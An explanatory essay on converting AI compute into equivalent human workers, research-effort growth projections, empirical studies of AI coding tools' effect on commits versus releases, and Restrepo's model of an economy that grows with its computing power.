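In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used prices to estimate how much human work AI chips could do. In METR's study, AI models cost about $80 to do work that took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. That was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. Nvidia's installed chips came to about four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran AI models, they could do the work of eight million people at any moment, or about 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

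The calculation assumes that AI companies charge what their computing costs them, that AI could do every white-collar job, and that the chips run all night. Counted in eight-hour days, the chips' work would replace 24 million people, or six per H100-equivalent, compared with about 15 in Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates are fairly close for such rough methods, although both rely on METR's tasks.

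Earlier estimates used other rates for human thought. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy assumed ten tokens a second and calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 digital workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed only 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue. At that rate, the same chips could run 1.8 million. Both estimates assumed that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's. If a model needed a thousand times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result, either count would fall by a factor of a thousand.

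Falling prices can raise these counts without any new chips. According to caseymilkweed, the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, the world's chips could replace 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But this price drop is for a fixed level of ability, so the savings buy more AI workers as good as GPT-4, which can't do jobs that require a newer, more expensive model.

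### Only the tasks that machines can do

The number of tokens needed to do an hour of human work varies by task, so a single total depends on the mix of tasks chosen. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thoughts would fill, but there were many tasks it couldn't do with any number of tokens, and for those OpenAI's chips could replace no workers. Epoch AI did not claim that OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees in 2025.

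Failures further complicate the exchange rate, because the cost comparisons in METR's study cover only runs in which the model succeeded. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each success, and someone has to check which one worked. Epoch AI puts the price of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for an engineer, so the model can fail several times and still be cheaper, unless checking its answers takes the engineer nearly as long as doing the work.

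Nordhaus's figure of two trillion clerks was a worker count of this kind. It covered only arithmetic, so it was clear which of a clerk's duties it left out. It is much harder to say what such a count leaves out for a language model.

### Research effort that grows 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the same unit to research. They define *AI research effort* as the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems running at one time. They multiply two yearly growth factors to get its growth:

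10 (cheaper running of a model of given ability) × 2.5 (more inference compute) = 25

To support the factor of ten, they point out that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Using finished models better, for example by giving them tools, might triple the growth to 75-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

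"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, because 25-fold annual growth is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The gap is much smaller when measured by doubling time. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months at that rate, about 80 times faster than human effort, which doubles every 18 years. Growth of 25-fold a year would produce a trillion-fold rise in less than nine years.

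The 25-fold figure describes how fast the supply of machine work grows, and says nothing about how much research machines can do today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match the combined research effort of humans within two decades. They then give two scenarios for the decade after that:

| Growth over the decade | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1,000-fold |
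| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Inference compute | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

(Elsewhere they give the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but the factors in their table multiply to ten million.)

A trillion-fold increase lies between these scenarios. Most of it would come from more training compute and better algorithms, and relatively little from having more chips to run models on. This assumes that each doubling of training compute and algorithmic progress combined halves the cost of running a model of given ability. The aggressive scenario also needs AI systems to improve AI software in a self-sustaining loop, which MacAskill and Moorhouse give about an even chance.

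Even on their assumptions, technology advances far less than research effort. Their model allows for ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad argued, and for researchers working at the same time partly duplicating each other's work. Research effort has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In the conservative scenario it rises ten-million-fold, which produces a little over 300 years of progress in that decade, about 30 times the usual pace.

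MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the objection that research needs laboratories, experiments and waiting time as well as thought. A drug trial, for example, can't finish until patients have had time to respond. They reply that progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. With so much more thinking available, researchers could also plan every experiment very carefully and replace some with simulations. Robots could eventually do the physical work, although MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person. To allow for all these delays, they raise their estimate of the growth in research effort needed for a century of progress from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

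That extra factor of ten is a guess, and a lot depends on it. The argument about averages works for fields that can advance separately, such as mathematics, but less well for a new battery, which can't be finished without chemistry, factories and safety tests.

### From written code to released software

Software is a good place to check whether more machine labour leads to more finished products, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. A programmer saves changes as a *commit*, proposes a set of commits to colleagues in a *pull request*, and packages the program for users as a *release*.

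In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and identified when each started using AI. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code under supervision; and agents that work on a task alone and submit the result. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

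| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen.

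Programmers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, and they may adopt one just when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in private. They ran the same comparison on two tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects, which is reassuring. The figure for releases is weaker than the others because it covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. The data also come from public projects, and all releases count equally, whether they fix a typo or add a year's worth of features.

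*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company, using internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so the setting was about as favourable as one could find.

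The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase happened across the whole company and may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of adoption of only 14 to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

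The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. Spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. So the company was buying much more machine labour for each additional piece of output, and nobody measured what the output was worth to customers.

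The size of the effect varies across other studies. He and colleagues cite experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, and one in which experienced developers were 19% slower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that this has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The studies cover different tools and people, which probably explains much of the variation. None of them found that finished output grew nearly as fast as the volume of code.

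### How one slow stage limits the rest

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by *bottlenecks*. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with new effort, such as reviewing or testing. If the amount of code rises by a factor A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the code, the percentage by which output rises at first when the amount of code rises 1%. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is close to zero, code and human effort have to grow together, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate from the pattern in their table that σ is about 0.25.

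The table shows how much one stage's output rises under this formula if machine input grows a trillion-fold and human input stays constant.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Machine input has a weight of 50% | Machine input has a weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the estimate for software) | 1.26-fold | 2.15-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 | 1 million-fold | 63 billion-fold |
| 2 | 250 billion-fold | 810 billion-fold |

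With σ at 0.25 and a weight of 50%, the 2.8-fold rise in commits would raise the next stage's output 1.24-fold, and a trillion-fold rise would raise it barely any further. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, and a trillion-fold rise in machine labour increases it enormously even though people do no more than before.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from a few years of data on one kind of work. The formula also holds the human effort at each stage fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. Programmers who no longer need to write code can spend that time reviewing it. If writing and reviewing had each taken half their day, they could now review twice as much, so the ceiling would be higher, though there would still be one.

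Machines can also take over the slow stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but this is a crude check that misses many kinds of fault. If companies can keep automating one stage after another, we can infer little about 2100 from today's ceiling.

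### An economy that grows with its chips

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if machines could eventually take over every stage. He divides all work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Producing energy and food probably belongs here. *Supplementary* work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

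For each kind of work, the amount done is

human labour + (computing power ÷ α)

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, so that machines can do anything a person can do if they have enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

It follows that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people. Suppose they did only half of it. Their half would keep growing while the human half stayed the same size, and the human half would hold back everything else. Moving some computing power to the human half would then raise output, so a well-functioning market would move it. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output settles at

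Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is a constant. Computing power and human labour are now added together, so a fixed amount of human labour no longer limits the total. As Q grows, H becomes a negligible part of the sum, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. People can still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them, and their share of all income falls towards zero.

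If machines also do scientific research, output grows faster. In a draft from July 2025, Restrepo assumes that each discovery makes the next one harder, to a degree β, and finds that output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. If β is 2, output would grow 1.5 times as fast. Output growth still accelerates only if growth in computing power does, so this isn't Kurzweil's accelerating growth.

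Restrepo's results don't contradict the ceiling that Demirer and colleagues found. The ceiling applies as long as people have to do some essential stage themselves, and Restrepo assumes that no such stage remains. He argues that enough computing power could make up even for the lack of a human touch, since few parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. That is plausible for diagnosis, but less so for work that people value because a person does it, or for decisions that the law reserves for people. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit from the world he describes.)

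### A trillion times more machine labour

A trillion times Epoch AI's seven million digital workers would be 7 × 10¹⁸, or almost 900 million for every person alive. If they could do only design work, and the supply of builders, land and bricks stayed the same, we would get much better houses but not many more of them. The digital workers would also raise the value of whatever they couldn't supply, so landowners and those with the right to approve buildings might gain more than anyone else.

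Under Restrepo's assumptions the result is far larger, but still well short of a trillion-fold. The chips of January 2026 performed about 3 × 10²² operations per second. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, replacing all eight billion takes 8 × 10²⁴, so people supply nearly all of Q + H at the start. Multiplying Q by a trillion then raises output about four billion-fold. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁸, the top of the range Restrepo uses, output rises about four million-fold.

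Both figures assume that machines can already do everything and that nothing except work is scarce. Restrepo's formula has no separate place for land, metals or energy. For physical work he treats Q as a bundle of computing power and energy, so energy would also have to grow a trillion-fold, which is more than the Earth's sunlight allows. If computing power rose only 70 million-fold, roughly the limit for conventional chips on Earth, the same formula implies that output would rise between about 260-fold and 260,000-fold, depending on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Even a 260-fold rise would be extraordinary for an economy that now grows by a few per cent a year, though it would still require machines to learn to do all the essential work.
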